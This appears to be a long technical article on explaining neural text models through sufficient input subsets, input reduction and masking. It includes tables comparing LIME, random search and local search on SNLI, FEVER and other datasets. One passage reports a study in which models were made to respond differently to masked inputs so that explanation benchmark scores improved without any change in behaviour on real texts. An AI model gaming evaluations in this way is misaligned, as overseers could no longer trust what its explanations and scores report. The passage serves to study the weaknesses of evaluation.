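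The search needed fewer words, even though the words it chose typically mattered less individually. Masking one word from a search set changed the predicted aroma rating by a median of 0.011, compared with 0.021 for a word from a perturbation set. The search may have done better because some words affect the prediction in combination, as "not" and "bad" do.

Most aroma reviews had only one or two sufficient subsets. BackSelect generally began by removing the words that counted against the prediction. The predicted rating hardly changed until the last few words were removed, when it fell quickly and steadily. The recovery in the handwritten 9 may therefore be less common in reviews like these.

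People had also marked the sentences about aroma in 994 reviews that the model did not see in training. Keeping only these sentences often failed to preserve the prediction. In one review, it lowered the predicted rating from 0.93 to 0.62. When the marked sentences preserved the prediction, the words the search found were more likely to come from them (the correlation was 0.49). So when the search finds words outside the sentences a person would choose, it may be correctly showing that the model relies on something else.

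### Known DNA patterns as an answer key

Nobody knows for certain which words an LSTM should use to judge a beer's aroma, but biologists know a good deal about transcription factors, proteins that help control genes by binding to DNA. Many of these proteins favour a short pattern of bases called a motif. The public database JASPAR records how likely each base is at each position of a motif.

Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each for one transcription factor. On each dataset, they trained a convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns, to predict whether the factor would bind to a stretch of 101 bases. They then measured how far each method's explanations diverged from the known motif. The search's explanations were significantly closer to the motif than those of every alternative (p ≤ 0.00001 in each comparison), and the search usually found only one sufficient subset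 per sequence.

This is stronger evidence than short length alone, because the motifs come from outside the model. But it rests on the assumption that a network must learn the motif to predict binding accurately. A network could also predict binding from other bases that tend to occur near binding sites, and a faithful explanation would then score badly for showing them.

### Comparing models by their subsets

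One subset explains one prediction, but subsets from many reviews can show what a model generally relies on. Carter and colleagues grouped the aroma subsets by the words they shared. For positive predictions by the LSTM, one group contained names of tropical fruit, such as "grapefruit mango pineapple", and another contained variations on "creme brulee". Subsets for negative predictions included "skunky", "rancid" and "rice rice".

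They also trained a CNN on the same reviews. Its accuracy was almost identical to the LSTM's, so test results gave little reason to prefer either, but grouping both models' subsets together showed clear differences. All the subsets consisting of "delicious", "wow" or "very nice" came from the CNN, while 70% of those in a group built around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. "Delicious" praises a beer's taste, so the CNN was apparently worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from general praise. "Budweiser" alone was enough for a negative aroma prediction in 22 cases, and most of the subsets in its group came from the CNN.

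A subset from one model was usually insufficient for the other. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that even two image classifiers of the same design can differ in this way. One network classified images with 94.8% accuracy from just the 5% of pixels chosen by its own backward search. A second network, trained from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on those pixels. An explanation of this kind therefore applies to one trained model and may no longer hold after retraining.

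### Faster searches and newer models

The 2020 paper also introduced a faster search, Batched Gradient SIS. At each step, it computes one gradient to estimate the effect of masking each remaining feature, then masks a batch of features. With p features and batches of size b, finding each subset takes on the order of p/b gradient computations. For a 200-word review and batches of ten, that would be about 20 gradients instead of 20,100 forward passes, though each gradient takes more computation than a forward pass.

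The faster search made it practical to explain predictions on ImageNet photographs, including many whose sufficient pixels look meaningless to people. Its sets always reach the threshold, but they may be larger than those from the original method. Some words in them may also be unnecessary, because the search no longer tests each word separately. It also requires the model's gradients, which a company offering a model over the internet may not provide.

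The original experiments used LSTMs and CNNs, which were typical of 2018 and small enough to run tens of thousands of times for one explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later applied the method to larger pre-trained models, GPT, BERT and XLNet, in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) tested it on BERT in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* The search took an average of 14.9 seconds per film review, while a model trained to output the words sufficient for its own prediction took about a thousandth of a second.

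## When the smallest sufficient set is nonsense

The beer reviews yielded sufficient subsets such as "grapefruit mango pineapple", which a person might also have chosen. In the same year, a similar search on other tasks found sets that make no sense to people. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) calls this search "input reduction". It repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the remaining words, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

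A word's importance here is its leave-one-out score. Computing exact scores would take one forward pass per word at every step, so Feng and colleagues estimated them from a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole input. They report that the estimated and exact scores led to the same words being deleted.

Deleting the least important word at each step follows only one path and may miss shorter sets. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions of the input and tries deleting any of the few least important words from each. They used a beam width of five because wider beams gave similar results. Unlike the search by Carter and colleagues, input reduction has no confidence threshold, so a set counts as sufficient if the model still gives the same answer.

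### A question reduced to one word

Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact.

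In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The Sufficiency score, where lower is better, is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, so "did" counts as an excellent explanation by this measure.

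Such results were typical. The average reduced input had 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the remaining words could justify the answers. They took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and asked one group of people to do the task with the original inputs and another group to do it with the reduced ones. The model answered both versions correctly, because input reduction never changes its prediction, but people did much worse on most of the reduced inputs. The last column gives people's results after a change to the models' training, described below.

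| Task | Original input | Reduced input | Reduced input, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers, and the others are accuracy percentages. People also saw each reduced input next to a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. On SQuAD they preferred the version from the search 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

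### A strange model or a strange input?

A set like {did} may show that the model hardly uses the question. But the search may instead have found an input that the model never learned to handle, in which case the model's answer to "did" alone reveals little about how it answered the full question.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples supports the first reading. A paragraph about the Super Bowl says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the gradient ranks "Broncos" as its least important word. With that word removed, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model still predicted Stanford with almost the same confidence. Only one word was missing, so the input was fairly close to a normal question. The model's answer apparently did not depend on the team's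 name, and a salience ranking of the full question would have shown this too.

Some of the leftover words also appear to carry real statistical information. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a second network with a different design, and it matched the first network's prediction 81.3% of the time, far above chance for three possible labels. This is consistent with the known finding that a model can learn to predict many SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone.

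Li and colleagues, who applied sufficient input subsets to software tasks, likewise suggest that unreadable fragments may contain real statistical signals from the dataset. Their models performed about as well with these fragments as with full inputs. But they trained the models on the masked or reduced inputs, so the results show that a model can learn to use the fragments, but not that a model trained on full text does so.

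The second reading fits the later steps of a reduction better. In another SQuAD example, "advertisement" was the most important word in the question at one step and the least important at the next, after the search deleted one supposedly unimportant word. Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for confidence in the right answer to real questions, but doesn't train it to be unsure about fragments that have no right answer. Versions of the SQuAD model saved early in training gave similar results, so training for less time didn't help.

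A model's behaviour on masked inputs can be almost unrelated to its behaviour on full ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this by making models respond differently to the two kinds of input, which is possible because masked inputs are easy to recognise. The change improved the Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness scores without altering any prediction or explanation on the original texts.

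Both readings can be right about different steps of the same reduction. When removing "Broncos" from an otherwise complete question doesn't change the model's answer, that is good evidence about how the model processes questions. Its answer to a single leftover word is much weaker evidence, even though that word also passes the sufficiency test.

### Teaching the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the problem, one remedy is to train the model to be unsure about reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and then fine-tuned each model to maximise

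Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers the normal examples x with their correct answers y. The second covers the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all answers, and λ sets the weight of the second sum.

Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and from 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA. The average reduced input grew to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

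Some increase in length was unsurprising, because the fine-tuning penalises confidence on the kind of short input that the search had found before. The human results are better evidence that the new sets make more sense. People's scores on reduced SQuAD questions rose by about 20 points but remained far below their scores on full questions, and their scores on neutral SNLI examples fell slightly.

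### Why off-distribution inputs make misleading explanations

Input reduction shows that off-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, can produce odd explanations, but it is less obvious why that makes the explanations wrong. Hase and colleagues are unconvinced by the common objection that, when confidence drops after a word is removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the change in output. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

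Their own objection is that such explanations are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect a highlighted word to reflect what the model has learned from data about that word as evidence, not the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, or settings that the designer chose before training. The training data limits these influences on familiar inputs, but not on off-distribution ones.

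Their simplest example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, such as "good" as positive and "gross" as negative. To measure the importance of a word, we replace it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Each input has only one word, so every masked input is the same: a single mask token. The importance of "good" is then

f("good") − f(mask)

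where f is the model's confidence in "positive". The dictionary never pairs the mask token with a sentiment, so the model can't have learned the second term from it.

For example, suppose we train the model twice with different seeds, and both versions give "good" a confidence of 0.98. If one gives the mask token 0.55 and the other 0.95, the importance of "good" is 0.43 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The explanations could differ this much even if the two models agreed on every word in the dictionary. Scores such as Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness have the same weakness when they depend on predictions for masked inputs.

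How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know what a model learned from its data has reason to discount the effects of the seed. An engineer who needs to know how one deployed model will respond to incomplete text may want those effects included, since users will encounter them.

### Five ways to remove a word

Some removal methods produce more familiar inputs than others. To compare five methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT) on each of two datasets, SNLI and the film-review sentences of SST-2. They used each method to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each text and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing words always loses information, but all five methods removed the same share of tokens at random, so the researchers took differences in accuracy as a sign of how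 unfamiliar each method's inputs were.

| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | It keeps its place, but the model ignores it when combining information from different tokens | One of the two best |
| Mask token | The mask token replaces it | One of the two best |
| Deletion | It disappears and the text gets shorter | Up to 4.72 points below attention masking (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
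| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Marginalising | A language model fills the gap several times, and the predictions are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

On SNLI, the better of the top two methods beat the third-best by up to 1.61 points with BERT and 5.48 points with RoBERTa. The mask token's good result makes sense, because BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words during pretraining. However, pretraining typically masks only about 15% of the tokens, whereas a test of a small sufficient subset may mask 95%.

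The poor result for marginalising is more surprising, since its inputs should look the most like real text. This may be because the filled-in words carry evidence of their own. Hase and colleagues also took the majority prediction over ten randomly masked copies of each text for the other four methods, but used only one copy for marginalising because it was so slow. A vote over ten copies draws on more of the original words, so at least part of the gap may come from the voting.

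### Training on masked copies

Training the model on inputs with words removed, which Hase and colleagues call Counterfactual Training, helps more than choosing a better removal method. They add a masked copy of every example to each training batch. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

A copy can keep its original label even when the words that justified it are gone, because the model sees many such copies. Those that keep only "the" and "of" will be labelled positive about as often as examples in the whole dataset, so the model can do no better than learn to be unsure. Those that keep "superb" will usually be labelled positive, so the model can learn to be confident. In the dictionary example, the mask token would appear with both labels, and the model's confidence on it would settle near the share of positive words whatever the seed. Feng and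 colleagues' fine-tuning, by contrast, pushes the model towards uncertainty on every reduced example, even when the remaining words contain a useful clue.

In a test with BERT on SNLI, Counterfactual Training improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between the removal methods, although attention masking still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing. Hase and colleagues did not train with marginalising, which would have been too slow.

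The cost in accuracy on complete inputs was small:

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

The average loss is 0.7 points. Explanations often score worse on Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness with the retrained models. Hase and colleagues still consider it a mistake to prefer a standard model for that reason, because its better scores partly reflect arbitrary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

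Because explanations may not carry over to a retrained model, Counterfactual Training also has to happen before anyone relies on the model.

### What random masking does not fix

A search looks for the masks that give the best score, and these may be rare among the random masks used in training. To match training to the explanations exactly, the model would have to learn from masks that the search had chosen. Hase and colleagues estimate that this could take up to a thousand times as many forward passes. The explanations would also keep changing as the model learned. When they used real explanations in only the last round of training, some scores were similar to those of standard models, which suggested that the models had become less robust than with random masks. They say they can't guarantee that Counterfactual Training removes the influence of the seed.

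As a comparison for their fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues also trained on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths as those from input reduction. This training did not make the sets that input reduction found any longer. They trained for uncertainty rather than the correct label, so the experiment doesn't directly test Counterfactual Training, but it does show that training on random examples may not prepare a model for the inputs a search will find.

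Training on masks from an explanation method can cause a different problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that the pattern of gaps may reveal the label, so a retrained model can learn to predict the label from the positions of the missing words. They instead fine-tune a copy of the model on random masks and let the test remove no larger a share of an input than training did, so the test inputs stay familiar to the model. However, if the limit is 50%, the test can never show the model a 5% subset on its own, which is necessary to test whether that subset is sufficient.

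Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training and checked whether it worked. They masked each example in half of every batch at its own random rate, between 0% and 100%, and left the other half intact. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa models lost no accuracy on unmasked inputs, though they needed about twice as many passes through the training data.

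One check used fully masked texts. Only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, while models trained on masked text reached that level. Another check compared the models' internal activity on texts masked according to an explanation with their activity on randomly masked texts. For models trained on masked text, a statistical test generally found no sign that the explanation's masks were off-distribution.

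This is encouraging, because the masks in the second check weren't random. But finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. Madsen and colleagues also removed the most important words first, so their heavily masked texts contained the least important ones. The check therefore didn't cover texts like a small sufficient subset, which keeps the words that matter most.

Even with perfect training on masked inputs, a small sufficient set can leave out words the model used. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues in which a model decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough for the answer "more 8s", so a search can return just that digit, although the model counted all the 8s and 1s in the full list. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because a digit can turn out to be unnecessary even though the model used it.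 Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the goal rather than the search. If we want the words that a model used, we have to define "used" precisely and search for that. This is a fair reply, but it also means that we should not present a sufficient subset as a list of everything the model used.

### Nonsense and removal in newer models

Feng and colleagues experimented on models that predate transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and today's large language models, but the problem persists in transformers. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) tested fine-tuned RoBERTa models on altered sentences that people judged invalid. It found that calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, did not improve how the models responded to these sentences.

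Large language models can even do better with nonsense than with the original text. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) searched for subsets of a prompt's tokens that improve a model's results on a task. One popular prompt is a full sentence telling the model to reason step by step so that it can be sure of its answer. Their search cut it to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. Similar gains appeared across tasks and models. Salience scores did not reliably show which tokens to cut.

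These subsets differ from explanations because each prompt serves many inputs and is chosen for accuracy, not to preserve a single prediction. For the same reason, they are harder to dismiss as accidents. Wang and colleagues chose their prompts on one set of examples and tested them on another, so the models also performed well with ungrammatical text on new questions. A sufficient subset that looks like nonsense is therefore not necessarily meaningless to the model.

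The choice of removal method still affects results on these models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the top 20% of tokens from a ranking and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the top tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. In 5 of 28 cases, switching the removal method changed whether attention rankings were judged better than random.

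In the most extreme case, a Llama 3.2 model on an SNLI-based task, the top tokens beat random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. Deletion usually gave the better result on short texts, but for most models replacement did better on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very unnatural text. In 18 of 56 deletion tests, which included both gradient and attention rankings, the top tokens did worse than random ones. A Sufficiency score with no random comparison would not reveal this.

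Some changes of method matter less. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared ways of scoring tokens, first replacing the removed tokens with zeros and then with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in an input. On LLaMA and Qwen models, the new scoring methods kept their position relative to the older ones. But both replacements keep the text at its original length, so this change was milder than the one Basu and Chakraborty made.

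Retraining a large language model on masked text is expensive, and impossible for users who can reach it only over the internet. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper correction. They start from the observation that removing features often pushes predictions towards one particular class. In their example, a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are masked, although the tumour is still visible. They leave the model as it is and adjust only its output scores z:

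corrected scores = Wz + b

Sridhar and colleagues choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the full input as often as possible. On medical images, tables and questions, including tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this correction often matched or beat retraining. They conclude that the bias is often superficial.

That conclusion holds for a general drift towards one class, which is what they measured. The correction can't solve the problem that Feng and colleagues found, because it receives only the model's output scores. If a full question and a meaningless fragment produce the same scores, their corrected scores will also be the same.

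Researchers still disagree about whether masking is acceptable, and two papers from August 2026 take opposite positions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation is faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs behind it, and that methods based on removing words generally fail this condition. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this removes their meaning without creating off-distribution inputs. The evidence favours the stricter view. BERT learned to handle mask tokens in its original training, but most large language models learn by predicting the next token instead, and Basu and Chakraborty avoided masking with these models because it produced degenerate outputs.

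## A contest at equal cost on six datasets

Hase and colleagues compared ways to remove words, then used attention masking, one of the two best, to test rankings against searches. In the earlier beer-review experiment, the backward search ran the model about a hundred times as often as its closest rival, single-word perturbation. Hase and colleagues gave every method the same maximum number of model runs per explanation and the same limit on explanation length, so a search was much less likely to win just because it ran the model more times.

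The six datasets range from short sentences to texts of almost 500 tokens:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | 11 |
| SNLI | How one sentence relates to another | 24 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a passage | 120 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 279 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is right | 315 |
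| Evidence Inference | Whether a trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 482 |

The last four datasets pair each text with a question or claim. The methods could remove tokens only from the text, because the question or claim defines the task. A model may be able to guess some answers from the question and a few stray words. In those cases, the words in the explanation contribute little to a good Sufficiency score.

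For each dataset, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT-Base models in the ordinary way, each from a different random seed, and another ten with Counterfactual Training, which prepares a model for inputs with missing words. They then explained predictions on 500 test inputs per dataset.

Each explanation could normally use 1,000 forward and backward passes in total. LIME used 996 of them on masked copies of the text and 4 to test the result, according to the supplement to Hase and colleagues' paper. Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for each point on its path, so it could use 498 points. The searches compute the test score as they run, so they need no separate test.

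For Sufficiency, an explanation could keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, rounded up, and the reported score is the average over these four levels. In a 279-token text, that means 14, 28, 56 or 140 tokens. For Comprehensiveness, the explanation removes the same shares. The aim for Sufficiency is:

best explanation of size k = the set S of k tokens with the lowest f(full input) − f(S alone)

Since f(full input) is fixed, this is the set on which the model is most confident. The formula in the paper has arg max where it should have arg min, which would select the worst explanation, and its formula for Comprehensiveness has arg min where it should have arg max. The definitions and algorithms make clear what Hase and colleagues meant. Sridhar and colleagues still took their definitions of both scores from this paper in 2026.

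### Parallel Local Search

The method that did best, Parallel Local Search, improves ten random guesses by small steps:

1. Choose ten random sets of k tokens and score each with one forward pass.
2. From each current set, swap one kept token for one hidden token. If any of the ten runs has already scored the resulting set, keep swapping from there until you reach a set that none of them has scored.
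3. Score the new set. Move to it if it is better than the current set, and otherwise stay.
4. Stop when each run has used 100 passes, and return the best set that any run found.

The four-word review shows why one run may not be enough. Suppose a search for the best pair starts from {great, superb}, which gives 0.82. One swap leads to {great, not} at 0.79, {superb, not} at 0.77, {great, bad} at 0.40 or {superb, bad} at 0.38. All four are worse, so a search that tries only single swaps would stop here and miss {not, bad}, which gives 0.90 but is two swaps away.

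Other starting points help, because each of the four mixed pairs is only one swap from {not, bad}. The rule against scoring a set twice also helps. Once a run has scored all four neighbours of {great, superb}, its next walk has to pass through one of them, and only {not, bad} is left to score. So even a single run that starts in the trap finds the best pair by its sixth pass.

In a long text, a longer walk is unlikely to help a run escape a trap. A set of 14 tokens from a 279-token text has 14 × 265 = 3,710 neighbours, and a run can score only 99 sets after its first. Almost every swap therefore leads to an unscored set, which ends the walk after one step. A run will usually use up its passes before it has tried even 3% of one set's neighbours, which is too few to show whether it is in a trap.

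Hase and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 25 parallel runs and settled on ten. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set early on to avoid getting stuck, but preferred to accept only improvements. Each run has so few passes that it may not have time to recover from accepting a worse set.

More recent evidence suggests that swaps can recover much of what a ranking loses, even when they don't lead to the best set. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) studied individual attention heads, which a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens. In each of 180 cases from three models, it scored 24 token positions by measuring exactly how much deleting each one changed the model's next-token prediction. It then compared the four highest-scoring positions with all 10,626 possible sets of four.

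In 164 cases, the best set reduced the distortion of the model's prediction by at least 10% compared with the top four. In 157 of these, a single swap was enough for a 10% reduction. The best single swap achieved a median of 78% to 97% of the possible improvement, depending on the model. Repeated swapping reached the best set in only 25% to 69% of the cases with room for improvement.

The practical effect was small, since keeping the top four positions changed the model's most likely next token in only 4 of 180 cases. Mirzanejad also studied which tokens one attention head may use, a narrower problem than explaining a whole prediction. Still, the scores in this experiment were exact, so estimation error can't explain why the four top-scoring positions were so often not the best set of four.

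### Random guesses and other rivals

Random Search draws sets of exactly k tokens at random and keeps the best one. It is a useful baseline because a more complex search that can't beat it gains nothing from its added complexity.

Ordered Search uses a ranking to guide its search. It uses 250 passes to compute LIME scores and the other 750 to test sets in order of their total score, starting with LIME's own top k. A set's total must be the sum of its tokens' individual scores. Hase and colleagues note that if pairs of tokens also had scores, even finding the highest-scoring set would become computationally intractable. The order therefore can't account for how "not" and "bad" combine.

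Two other searches use gradients. Taylor Search also makes swaps, but it uses the gradient to predict which swap will help most instead of trying swaps at random. Gradient Search gives every token a probability of being kept, samples sets of tokens from these probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities using the gradient. Hase and colleagues also included Anchors, an earlier method that looks for words that keep the prediction the same even when the other words vary.

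### What each method found

These are the results on three of the datasets, in percentage points. "Retrained" means that the model had Counterfactual Training.

| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency (lower is better), standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness (higher is better), standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
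| | Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| | Random Search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 20.78 | 9.05 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| | Random Search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| FEVER | LIME | −0.24 | 0.39 | 33.86 | 22.06 |
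| | Integrated Gradients | 9.72 | 4.99 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
| | Random Search | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −2.04 | −3.66 | 37.72 | 24.07 |

Excluding SST-2, whose sentences are very short, the five remaining datasets and two kinds of model give ten comparisons for each score. Parallel Local Search had the best Sufficiency in all ten and the best Comprehensiveness in nine. The exception was MultiRC with retrained models, where LIME scored 28.57 and Parallel Local Search scored 26.96.

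More surprisingly, Random Search beat LIME on Sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons. LIME won only on Evidence Inference with retrained models. Random Search's margin varied widely: it was 21.5 points on SNLI with standard models but less than 0.1 on MultiRC with retrained ones.

On SNLI, the small number of possible sets explains much of this. A 24-token text has 276 sets of two tokens, the size allowed at the 5% level, and 2,024 sets of three, the size allowed at 10%. A thousand random draws will cover most of the two-token sets and a good part of the three-token sets. LIME runs the model just as often but condenses the results into one number per token. It then returns the top-ranked tokens without comparing that set with any other of the same size.

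That explanation can't hold for FEVER, where a 279-token text has about 1.4 × 10²³ sets of 14 tokens. Random sets probably do well there because many different sets leave the model confident, especially when the claim stays in the input. The model already lost almost no confidence on FEVER with the tokens LIME chose, so a search could improve Sufficiency only slightly.

Random guesses are less likely to do well on Comprehensiveness. If the evidence is in three words, all three have to be removed, and a random choice of 14 tokens from 279 includes them all only about once in 9,800 tries. LIME beat Random Search on Comprehensiveness in seven of the ten comparisons, by up to 7.5 points. LIME also gives more weight to masked copies close to the original, which suits a test that removes 5% of the tokens better than one that keeps only 5%.

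Parallel Local Search beat Random Search by up to 17 points in Comprehensiveness, on BoolQ with standard models. On SNLI the gain was at most 1.6 points, because Random Search already found sets close to the best. In Sufficiency, Parallel Local Search had its largest lead over all other methods on Evidence Inference with retrained models, where it beat LIME, the next best, by 5.4 points.

Ordering the search by LIME scores added little. Ordered Search had better Sufficiency than Random Search in only three of ten comparisons. Its Comprehensiveness was usually better than Random Search's, but was below plain LIME's on all four datasets with long texts. In a long text, the first 750 sets in LIME's order probably differ only slightly from one another. Using the passes to estimate the scores more accurately seems to have worked better.

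Gradient Search scored worse than Random Search in all 20 comparisons, and Taylor Search, which is also gradient-based, did so in 19, so searching doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Anchors also scored worse in all 20, but it is designed for a different goal, which these scores don't measure.

The test may understate how well two of the rankings can perform. Integrated Gradients used a row of mask tokens as its baseline, while the test hid words from attention, so the method's scores were based on a different kind of removal. LIME avoided this mismatch because its masked copies used the same removal method as the test. Hase and colleagues also tried a plain gradient score, which did far worse than LIME, with a Sufficiency of 59.41 for standard models on SNLI. They added up the components of each token's gradient, which lets positive and negative components cancel out, so the result is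 weak evidence about scores based on the gradient's size.

Hase and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with retrained RoBERTa models, and the order at the top stayed the same:

| Dataset | Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 24.42 | 71.30 |
| | Random Search | 11.52 | 81.43 |
| | Parallel Local Search | 9.73 | 83.44 |
| FEVER | LIME | 1.22 | 25.09 |
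| | Random Search | 1.10 | 22.46 |
| | Parallel Local Search | −0.40 | 27.61 |

On two datasets, they also measured confidence in log-odds, which avoid the ceiling effect near a probability of 1. Parallel Local Search still had the best Sufficiency score on both.

All these figures are averages over the four lengths, so they don't show whether search helps most at 5%, where there is the least room for redundant words.

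### Short sentences with a known best answer

On long texts, nobody knows how far the best set a search finds is from the best set possible. Hase and colleagues measured this gap on SST-2 by testing every possible set for the 500 shortest test sentences, most of which have ten tokens or fewer.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, retrained | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, retrained |
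|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Random Search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
| Parallel Local Search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Parallel Local Search matched exhaustive search on Sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of it on Comprehensiveness. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a ten-token sentence has only 252 sets of five tokens and fewer of any other size. A search that never scores the same set twice will test every set of a given size well within 1,000 passes.

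The comparison is more informative about LIME, which fell about 3 points short of the best possible Sufficiency and almost 4 short of the best Comprehensiveness. A ten-token sentence has 1,024 subsets, and LIME ran the model 996 times. It samples subsets at random, so it repeats some and misses others, but lack of data is unlikely to be the main problem. Most of the gap probably comes from reducing the model's behavior to one score per token. The gap is modest, and some users may accept it to get a ranking they can cut at any length.

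### When one budget has to cover four lengths

The main comparison gives search and LIME equal numbers of passes for an explanation of one length, but not for all four lengths together. LIME uses about 1,000 passes to rank the words once, and that ranking supplies the explanations at every length. A search has to start again for each length, so it used 4,000 passes to produce the four explanations behind each averaged score.

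Hase and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which each search had 1,000 passes for all four levels together, or 250 per level. LIME was now significantly better in 8 of 24 comparisons, while the searches were better in 15. These are the Comprehensiveness scores on retrained models for the four datasets with long texts:

| Dataset | LIME, 1,000 passes for all levels | Random Search, 250 per level | Parallel Local Search, 250 per level | Parallel Local Search, 1,000 per level |
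|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.26 | 27.58 | 31.98 | 47.80 |
| FEVER | 22.06 | 16.58 | 15.22 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | 28.57 | 19.95 | 17.46 | 26.96 |
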